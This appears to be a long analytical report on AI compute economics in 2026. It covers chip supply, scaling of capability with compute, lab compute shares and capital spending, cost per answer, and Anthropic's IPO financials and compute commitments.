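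Grid rules are also unsettled. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change how they connect large users. OpenAI has agreed that Georgia Power may cut supply to a planned site by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. That eases the strain on the grid, but some of OpenAI's chips may sit idle at those times.

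The last step, putting chips into service, takes only weeks or months after delivery, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But one late supplier can delay everything else. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because rented computing capacity was arriving late, and that the company now expects that capacity in the first half of 2027.

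A lab can skip most of the chain by renting a finished data centre. Anthropic made its first deal with SpaceX in May 2026, and capacity began to arrive that month. But only a company with spare capacity can offer such a deal, and someone had to build the data centre months or years earlier.

### What ten times the compute buys

Capability keeps rising with compute, but each equal step requires a multiple of the previous compute instead of a fixed addition. During training, a model's prediction error roughly follows a power law:

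error = A × compute^(−α)

A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the error to about 89% of its original level, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 89% of that. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute. One likely reason for these shrinking gains is that a model learns common patterns early, and the remaining ones are so rare that it needs far more text to learn them.

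ECI scores behave in a similar way, with about 15 more points for every tenfold increase in training compute. For two labs with equally good methods:

lead in ECI points ≈ 15 × log₁₀(compute ratio)

| Training compute relative to a rival | Lead in ECI points | Lead in time at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.6 | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 times | 2.6 | 2 months |
| 3 times | 7.2 | 6 months |
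| 10 times | 15 | 1 year |

Having slightly more compute than a rival therefore gives a lab very little advantage. The lab needs several times as much before its advantage exceeds what the rival could gain from one good research idea.

Recent progress fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the best ECI score rose by a roughly steady 15 points a year. If training compute had also quadrupled each year, then under the formula compute would account for about nine of those points and better methods for the other six.

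But final training runs didn't grow that smoothly. GPT-5's was smaller than GPT-4.5's, partly because labs now put more compute into experiments and later stages of training. The evidence therefore supports the idea that more compute helps throughout development more strongly than the older idea that the biggest final run wins. Labs also found better methods over the same period, and the evidence can't separate their effect from that of compute.

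If chip supply grew 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and labs' training compute grew at the same rate, compute would add about 3.5 points a year instead of 7. Progress would then depend more on methods, and newcomers would find it harder to match a lab that already had a large fleet of chips.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts every fleet into H100 equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI works mostly from figures for power and spending. These are its estimates for the end of 2025:

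| Lab | Compute used, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The top two, OpenAI and Anthropic, are too close to rank. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute, which by the formula is worth two months of progress if both labs used their compute in the same way. Anthropic could make up that gap with better methods.

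Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and its own TPUs made up about three-quarters of that share.

Much of that capacity goes to work outside Google's AI lab, DeepMind. If OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the world total was 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents. Google would then have owned three to four million, of which DeepMind used between a third and a half. The rest served Google's cloud customers, search engine and advertising systems.

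By the same arithmetic, the five labs together used a third to a half of the world's AI compute. They can grow faster than the world total for a while by taking over the rest, but that would only double or triple their compute. After that, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues, their growth would depend on how many chips the industry can make.

Capital expenditure gives some idea of who will own the next generation of data centres. Fitzgerald puts the four largest builders' combined total at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year:

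| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

Amazon's figure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat like purchases. Without them, it is $75.8 billion. Google spent about 35% of its technical infrastructure money on data centres, which can last for decades, and 65% on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. SpaceX plans to spend on a similar scale. Finance.ua puts SpaceX's capital expenditure at $88.1 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027. The 2027 figure is more than Amazon plans to spend this year.

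OpenAI and Anthropic have matched this scale with contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion of signed compute contracts for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI, whose contracts include about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The OpenAI total is only a rough guide because AIStockWire is a small tracker that includes optional extra capacity at full value, and OpenAI hasn't published its terms.

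*TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, about a quarter of its total power at the end of 2025. A campus it leased in August has a planned capacity of 10 gigawatts, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. That is five times OpenAI's power at the end of 2025, but most of the work, from obtaining chips to connecting to the grid, remains to be done.

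Published totals for Anthropic's planned spending range from $518 billion to $901 billion because they come from different filings and count different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is based on the October prospectus. The November amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, most of it for compute, with payments running to 2045. Anthropic expects to incur about half of that, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year.

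Adding these contracts to the capital expenditure in the table would count the same data centres twice. When Anthropic commits money to Google, for example, Google uses that commitment to justify spending on data centres.

### Owning, renting and supplying a competitor

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, yet they use about as much as labs whose parent companies own enormous fleets of computing hardware. The account's second premise, that rivals can't build as much, therefore matters less than it seems.

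Google rents computing capacity from outside while selling some of its own to a competitor. It runs Gemini on its own TPUs and sells TPU capacity to Anthropic, in which it also invests. According to Dwarkesh Patel, Google also reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price, the rate for renting without a long contract.

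Supplying Anthropic still makes sense for Google if it earns more from the contract and its Anthropic shares than it would gain by using the chips for Gemini. A large outside customer also lets Google order more TPUs, which may reduce the cost of each. But Google risks helping a competitor keep the best model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Microsoft are in a similar position, since both supply Anthropic, compete with it and resell Claude.

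Labs that rent computing capacity depend on the terms of their contracts. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use all the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the suppliers deliver, and it can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it. These terms are expensive if demand falls, but they give Anthropic a fairly secure supply.

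The first SpaceX deal was much less secure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX wanted the chips back for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that it normally orders a year or more ahead. Anthropic has since expanded its SpaceX deals to as much as $120.5 billion.

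Anthropic is also trying to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, power and daily operation of data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. This would give Anthropic more control over its compute without having to build the data centres itself. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts the payments under its five-year lease at $125.2 billion.

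### xAI had the largest data centre but not the best model

xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest builder ends up with the best model, Grok should have been near the top. Instead, Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. A composite index from November gave Grok 4.7 only 34 and GPT-6 Astra 57.

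The company with the largest site doesn't have the most total compute, though. Colossus 2 had about half the power that OpenAI was using across all its sites nine months earlier. SpaceXAI, as xAI was renamed after SpaceX acquired it, used about a third as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. By the formula above, that would put it about 7 ECI points behind even if its methods were equally good. The scale account therefore predicts a weak Grok if scale is measured by total compute instead of the size of a single site.

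SpaceX doesn't use all of its compute for Grok either. If Anthropic paid the same price per chip as Google under the original deal, its $1.25 billion a month would cover about 150,000 chips. Together with Google's 110,000, that would be about 260,000 chips used by Grok's competitors.

There is also a delay between opening a data centre and releasing a model trained there. In a May filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said that Grok 5 was then training at Colossus 2. Grok 5 is therefore a better test of what the site can do than Grok 4.7.

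These points explain why Grok trails the leading models, but not why it trails some models from smaller labs. On the November index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points more than Grok 4.7. Chinese labs generally have much less compute than their American competitors, so Moonshot probably used its compute better or learned more from others' models. This is evidence against the idea that compute alone decides the ranking.

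### Meta spent more than it gave its lab

Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 but didn't take the lead. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used one million H100 equivalents at the end of that year, a little over half as many as OpenAI. The figure is uncertain because Meta doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the lab and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Those systems are very profitable, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of compute.

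Another reason capital expenditure is a poor measure of a lab's present compute is that much of it pays for future capacity. A data center shell that Meta started in 2025 may not contain a working chip until 2027. Meta's total also leaves out some spending, because the company owns only a fifth of its Texas and Louisiana projects and will rent the rest.

The money may have helped Meta catch up. By September 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, before Google's new models overtook it. Meta also rebuilt its AI team and started a new family of models, Muse, so its progress wasn't due to compute alone. Muse is expensive to run, and Meta expects to improve its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Until it does, serving the model will use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

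The two companies' results don't disprove that compute helps, but they do show that you can't predict the best model from a company's capital budget or the size of its largest building. A proper test of the scale account would need a lab that uses several times as much compute as its rivals for research and training over a year or two. SpaceX could provide that test if it really spends $278 billion in 2027 and keeps most of the new capacity for Grok. If Grok then stayed behind for another two years, compute would look much less decisive.

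There is better evidence that scale is necessary for leading. OpenAI and Google held the ECI record between August 2025 and June 2026, and Anthropic held it in November. They were also the three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025. The causation could partly run the other way, because a lab with an excellent model can more easily raise money and rent chips. But no lab with a small fraction of their compute has held the record in this period, though several have stayed within months of it.

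### If compute becomes ten times dearer

Dwarkesh Patel begins his argument about prices by noting that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while the compute that labs use has been growing about threefold. If both trends continued through 2027, Anthropic's revenue would reach about $1 trillion, and its revenue per unit of compute would be more than three times what it was a year earlier.

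It could do that by using more of its compute to serve customers, by keeping more of what they pay, or by passing on a higher price for compute. Labs don't want to keep moving compute away from research, because they expect today's models to look weak within a year. If margins alone had to make up the difference, they would have to reach the mid-90s per cent, which Dwarkesh Patel considers implausible. So if revenue kept growing this fast, much of the increase would probably go into higher compute prices.

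He also calculates that if one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it could earn over $250,000 a year, or about $28 an hour, which is 15 times the spot price. His example price of $20 an hour, roughly ten times today's, is therefore less than the chip would be worth to someone who would otherwise hire an engineer.

Prices have moved in this direction. The spot price has risen more than 40% since its low in February, and large, secure clusters cost even more. But a tenfold price would be a 900% rise, and the argument depends on revenue growth that Dwarkesh Patel himself says has no deep reason to continue.

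The $250,000 figure is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that engineers' pay stays the same after millions of AI engineers enter the market. Dwarkesh Patel replies that skilled immigration hasn't lowered wages in the long run, but he admits that an increase this large and sudden might. One reader of his essay points out that AI can speed up drug design, but someone still has to test the drug on people, so an extra chip is worth much less once the trial is the bottleneck.

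The best historical objection comes from a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich bet that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, and he lost, because high prices encourage people to find more supply and use substitutes. Dwarkesh Patel thinks the supply of compute will respond more slowly, since nobody can quickly make more of the machines that print chips. His argument is convincing for the next few years. Over a longer period, engineers can get more work from each chip, and better algorithms would have the same effect as extra supply.

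If he is right, scarcity would favour the best models. Suppose a strong and a weak model each need one chip-hour for a task, and the strong model's maker charges $6 on top of the chip cost while the weak model's maker charges $2. If a chip-hour costs $2, the strong model costs $8 and the weak one $4, or twice as much for the strong model. If a chip-hour costs $20, they cost $26 and $22, and the strong model is only 18% more expensive. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. A strong model that also needs fewer chip-hours would have an even greater advantage.

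A company without revenue would find it very hard to catch up, because it would have to outbid labs that earn much more from each chip. Dylan Patel predicted in August 2026 that two labs would soon control most of the world's compute, and that prices would rise if labs outbid everyone else. Low-value uses such as generated short videos might disappear, freeing some chips for more valuable work.

Labs with long contracts would gain too if those contracts fix the price. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft might then look like bargains. A contract that the supplier can end with 90 days' notice would not protect a lab in this way, because the supplier could demand a higher price or find another customer.

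Chip owners would gain however their own models performed, but every chip they kept for themselves would cost them more in lost rent. If SpaceX can earn ten times as much by renting a chip to Anthropic, it needs a much better reason to use that chip for Grok. Scarcity could therefore make SpaceX richer but leave its AI lab further behind. Google would face the same choice over every TPU it keeps for Gemini.

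## Unit economics: what an answer costs and who can pay for the next model

A lab pays for its chips whether or not customers use them. Its finances therefore depend on how many useful answers it gets from each chip-hour and how long customers will pay more for those answers than they cost to produce.

### Building up the cost of an answer

cost per answer = attempts × tokens per attempt × cost of a chip-hour ÷ (tokens per busy chip-hour × utilisation)

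Utilisation is the share of paid chip time that the chip spends doing useful work. The number of tokens a chip processes per busy hour depends heavily on the model's size, because a model performs roughly two operations per token for every parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they cost less to run than models of the same size that use all of them.

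A hypothetical lab pays $2 for a chip-hour, close to the recent spot price of an H100. Each chip produces 500 tokens a second when busy, or 1.8 million an hour, but it is busy half the time, so it averages 900,000 an hour. A million tokens then cost $2.22, and an answer of 20,000 tokens costs 4.4 cents.

| Change | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 cents |
| Chips are busy 80% of the time | 2.8 cents |
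| Electricity costs twice as much | 4.6 cents |
| The model uses twice as many parameters per token | 8.9 cents |
| The model writes three times as many tokens | 13.3 cents |
| The model makes ten attempts | 44.4 cents |

The price of electricity has the least effect on what an answer costs. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 9 cents an hour out of the $2. A shortage of power, however, can stop a lab from switching on more chips.

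If demand falls at night, the lab can run extra attempts on idle chips for little more than the cost of electricity, because it has already paid for the chip time. A lab with a long queue of experiments can also use that time for research, which a company that only serves customers can't do.

Parallel attempts can also share the cost of reading a prompt. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a research paper that itemises the AI work behind it, lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol. New input costs $2.00 per million tokens, or $2.50 if the customer stores it for reuse. Rereading stored input costs $0.20 per million tokens, and output costs $10.00. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 10,000, a single attempt costs $0.30. Ten attempts that reuse the stored prompt cost $1.43, less than five times as much. The saving disappears when the prompt is short and most of the tokens are output.

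### Price per token and cost per completed task

Coding agents reread the same material many times, so list prices for new input and output are a poor guide to what they cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down their spending at Kimi K3's list prices. With the model set to think briefly, stored input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. The average price was therefore about $1 per million tokens, compared with $3 for new input and $15 for output.

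The cost of a successful answer also depends on how often agents succeed. On one of the five coding tasks in that study, agents working from the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time when they thought briefly and 99% of the time when they thought for longer. The short runs would have been cheaper per success only if each cost less than about 47% as much as a long one. Across ten descriptions of the same task that were more structured than the bug report, agents succeeded 99.6% of the time, so a customer can sometimes cut costs by writing a clearer request.

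Studies of AI prices reach different conclusions partly because they hold different things constant. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell almost 32-fold a year for the higher-performing models but only about 1.7-fold for the weakest. It also found that a significant part of the apparent progress on some benchmarks came from using more expensive models. A customer satisfied with last year's performance may therefore pay far less this year, while one who always buys the best model may pay more.

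Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) covers 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026, and calculates two prices. One is the list price of a million tokens, three-quarters of them input and one-quarter output. The other multiplies a model's list price by the number of output tokens it needs to complete a fixed set of tests. The two prices can move in opposite directions. If a new model's tokens cost half as much but it uses three times as many, the price per task rises by half.

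A coding agent's owner pays neither price. At Zhu's three-to-one mix, Kimi K3 costs $6 per million tokens, about six times the average in the agent runs, where most of the input was cheap to reread. The historical per-task prices are also weak because Artificial Analysis counted the tokens in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. About two-thirds of the per-task observations therefore use a later count. Because each model has only one count, its two prices always rise and fall together, and the two can diverge only when buyers switch models.

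Anthropic has begun to publish changes in cost per task. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical work. Anthropic attributes both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. Knowing its average price per token would help outsiders check this. 22V Research (2026) says most investors want that number, and argues that a low average price would be good news because competitors would have less room to push prices down further.

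### An invented lab that has to earn back $3 billion

Suppose a lab spends $3 billion developing a generation of models and sells access at a gross margin of 60%. It keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers, so it needs $3 billion ÷ 0.6 = $5 billion in sales to recover the development cost. At $500 million a month, this takes ten months. When a rival offers the same capability for less, the lab has to cut its price almost to the cost of serving, and further sales contribute almost nothing toward the development cost.

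| Period of advantage | Requests that get ten attempts for the price of one | Gross margin | Sales | Profit or loss after development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 60% | $6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 6 months | None | 60% | $3 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 12 months | 5% | 42% | $6 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 12 months | 10% | 24% | $6 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 12 months | All | −300% | $6 billion | −$21 billion |

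Halving the period of advantage turns a small profit into a large loss. The lab could still break even in six months by charging 40% more, but only if it lost no customers.

If a lab runs ten attempts at each request but charges for one, its serving cost rises from 40 cents to $4 per dollar of sales, and it loses money on every sale. It would have to quadruple its price to cover serving, and charge ten times as much to restore its margin. Even if only one request in six gets ten attempts, the margin falls to zero. This is a good reason for OpenAI to cap Pro messages and for Google to limit Deep Think by the compute it uses. Sharing prompt processing across attempts and using idle chips would lower the cost, but a lab that gave everyone ten attempts at the old price would still lose money.

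A $3 billion development bill is realistic. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $3 billion a quarter. Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, so it needed $3.5 billion of sales to recover $3 billion. After partner fees and marketing as well, it kept 66 cents and needed $4.5 billion. Its second-quarter sales were $11.6 billion.

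Anthropic also kept its customers for longer than the seven weeks or so that a typical model leads the ECI. It reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A lab's commercial advantage can evidently outlast its lead on the index, at least while demand is growing this fast.

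### What a company saves by designing its own chips

A lab that uses Nvidia chips pays for their manufacture and for Nvidia's profit. Google avoids paying that profit by designing its own TPUs, but it has to pay for the design and for software that makes the chips usable. Suppose designing a chip costs $2 billion, and each one then costs $25,000 instead of the $40,000 a supplier charges. The designer recovers its $2 billion after about 133,000 chips and is $13 billion ahead after a million. If its chip does only four-fifths as much work as the supplier's, matching one supplier chip costs $31,250, and the saving falls from $15,000 to $8,750 before counting the extra buildings and power.

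These numbers are all invented. Google doesn't publish what a TPU costs it, so any figure for its real saving is an outsider's estimate. Anthropic could make the fairest comparison, since it runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. But its stock-market filing doesn't break down its compute by chip type or give the contracts' capacity in gigawatts, so outsiders can't work out a cost per unit of computing from the contract values.

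Anthropic's choices are still some evidence that TPUs are competitive, since TPUs account for about half of the roughly $800 billion in compute deals that Tom's Hardware counted in October. But Anthropic may not have chosen them on price alone, because the companies behind the TPU deals also help finance those deals. The prices Anthropic pays also include a profit for those companies, so they don't measure how much Google saves by using TPUs for Gemini.

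Financing costs can offset part of the savings from a cheaper chip. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes debt that covers Anthropic's rent on chip systems from Broadcom. Anthropic doesn't pay the 9% interest in cash while the debt runs. The interest compounds instead, so a dollar left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.54.

A company that can borrow cheaply has an advantage even if it uses the same chips as its competitors. Repaying a $100 equipment loan in five equal yearly instalments costs about $129 in total at 9% interest and $112 at 4%, a saving of 13%.

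Lenders want protection too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo-managed funds commit $34.5 billion of debt for TPU systems. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Broadcom covers a limited part of the loss if the payments stop. The deal lets Anthropic get chips that it could not easily buy outright, but Anthropic depends on lenders and on Broadcom's willingness to share the risk.

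### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and lose

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, the day before it set its share price. These filings are a better source than the leaked figures people relied on before. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but it has not published a prospectus. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, expected OpenAI to list by early 2027.

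OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public only through a leak. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* attributes the leak to reporting by Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Net loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion | $8.3 billion | Audited, in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | $42.0 billion | Audited, in the prospectus |
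| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | −$0.69 billion | $80.7 billion | Company-stated, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | $23.3 billion | Company-stated, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | −$20.92 billion | $60.4 billion | Audited but leaked |

Anthropic's net losses are a poor measure of its business. Of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was a non-cash charge, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The charge came from notes that Anthropic had sold to raise money and that investors can convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accountants record that increase as a loss.

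Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then fell back into loss in the third. It blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic needed the short-term compute because it had underestimated demand, and such compute costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. If long contracts would have halved the $5.0 billion bill, better planning would have saved Anthropic $2.5 billion that quarter.

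Its gross margin of 85% in the first half also needs qualifying. The margin was 12% a year earlier and negative 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Counting free use of Claude as a serving cost would reduce the 85% to about 81%. Subtracting all compute costs, including research, leaves 45 cents of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic also had too few chips to meet demand, which kept its serving costs down. It warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

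In 2025, OpenAI lost $1.60 from operations for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic lost $1.76, or $1.43 without a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Comparing Anthropic's 2026 results with OpenAI's 2025 results would be unfair because OpenAI may have improved as sharply since then, though there are no comparable accounts to show it. OpenAI depends unusually heavily on Microsoft, which received nearly half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

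Leaked financial forecasts have been unreliable. In 2025, Anthropic's most optimistic plan projected revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026 and a gross margin of 77% by 2028. The company passed both in the first half of 2026. The same report included forecasts that OpenAI would lose $47 billion in 2028 and become profitable only in 2030, and those could be just as wrong in either direction.

### Who can pay for the next generation

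Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, up from $20.3 billion six months earlier. It then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees and bringing the total to about $211 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. The company could pay for about two years of those deals without any revenue.

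Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half. So Anthropic has not yet had to use up the money it raised.

Anthropic is at risk because it has agreed to pay for roughly $900 billion of compute over the coming years. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover this. If demand for Claude Code is close to saturation, the company could struggle to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasises that Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers, while its customers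 can mostly leave when they like. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The customer base has since broadened, and about 250 organisations now spend over $10 million a year.

Google doesn't have to pass these tests with every model. It can pay for Gemini out of profits from search advertising and cloud services, so Gemini can lose money for years without threatening the company. Anthropic's record share sale raised enough to cover less than five months of the capital expenditure planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Google's parent.

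In the invented example, a company like Google could sell at serving cost from the first day, and the lab with the $3 billion bill would never recover the money. Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory prices were a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Cheaper chips, a smaller model or a deliberate subsidy could each explain the low price, and Google hasn't published the costs that would show which it was.

Google's support has limits, since Amazon, Google and Meta together now spend more than they bring in. Google also gains when Anthropic does well, because it owns a stake in Anthropic that was worth about $149 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If a price war ruined Anthropic, Google would lose the value of that stake and one of its biggest cloud customers.

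### The loop through revenue

A more capable model earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as already happening at AI companies. They extend their condition for accelerating progress to include it:

research loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers > 1

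Compute can grow here, but only because revenue pays for it. Each term is a product of elasticities, as in the research loop. The middle term multiplies how strongly revenue responds to capability by how strongly capability responds to training compute and data. Loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can do so together. The calibrated value for the research loop alone was 0.56. If the other two terms were 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate.

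If a lab spends a constant share of its revenue on training compute and the price of compute doesn't change, the 15 ECI points that come with ten times the compute have to raise revenue more than tenfold for the loop through training compute to sustain itself.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If Anthropic gained 15 ECI points over the period, METR's estimate of its older pace, the strength of this loop was about 1.15, just above the threshold. At the newer pace of 29 points, the strength was about 0.6. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter to an annualized rate of 4.6-fold, which lowers the range to 0.3–0.7.

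Even these figures are probably too high, because they include growth that didn't come from better models. Revenue also rises when customers learn what AI can do or when a company hires more salespeople. If every lab improves at once, competition may lower prices and leave customers with most of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that one company's purchases hardly affect the price of chips, which is doubtful for a buyer with $900 billion in commitments.

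The revenue loop is slower than the research loop, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration. A lab's researchers can start using a new model the day it is ready, but revenue takes longer to have an effect because Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Compute it buys with revenue from November 2026 will arrive between November 2027 and May 2028, by which time Anthropic may have released several more generations of models.

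A lab can pay for its next model sooner by borrowing or selling shares, but it then depends on investors' confidence in its future revenue. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after it disclosed some of its finances. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. A lab that misses such a target could lose funding for compute just when it needs a better model to win customers back.

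Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers also rely on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. If that financing becomes scarce, Anthropic's computing capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all, even if Anthropic has plenty of cash.

### Selling compute or using it for research

Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for training, research and customers, and doesn't disclose the split. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, at most 44% went to paying customers.

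That is an expensive choice while chips are scarce. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If it could have sold more at the same price, moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers would have brought in about $6.8 billion, so the true cost of research would be far higher than the cost of the chips. The $6.8 billion is an upper limit, because the next customers would probably have paid less or used Claude for less valuable work. But Anthropic says demand exceeded its compute, and it paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity, so the lost sales were probably large.

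Customers notice the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying users faced usage limits and outages by April 2026, and dissatisfied users can go to a competitor. A lab that neglects research also loses customers, but later, when rivals release better models. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

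Two labs with the same total compute might divide it differently, with the first using 70% for customers and 30% for research, and the second doing the reverse. If research compute raises capability as training compute does, the second lab will be about 5.5 ECI points ahead, or a little over four months at the usual pace. If both charge the same prices, the first lab will earn 2.3 times as much. It can use that money to buy more compute, although most of the new compute will take a year or more to arrive. The second lab's choice pays off if customers will pay a large premium for a four-month lead, or if its extra research makes each chip more productive before the first lab's new chips are running.

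Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving cost rose from $1.14 to $6.80 in a year, so it could earn much more while giving customers a smaller share of its compute. Repeating that sixfold gain will be harder, and revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter.

Public investors often prefer profits now, but they will have little power to force Anthropic to sell more of its compute. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

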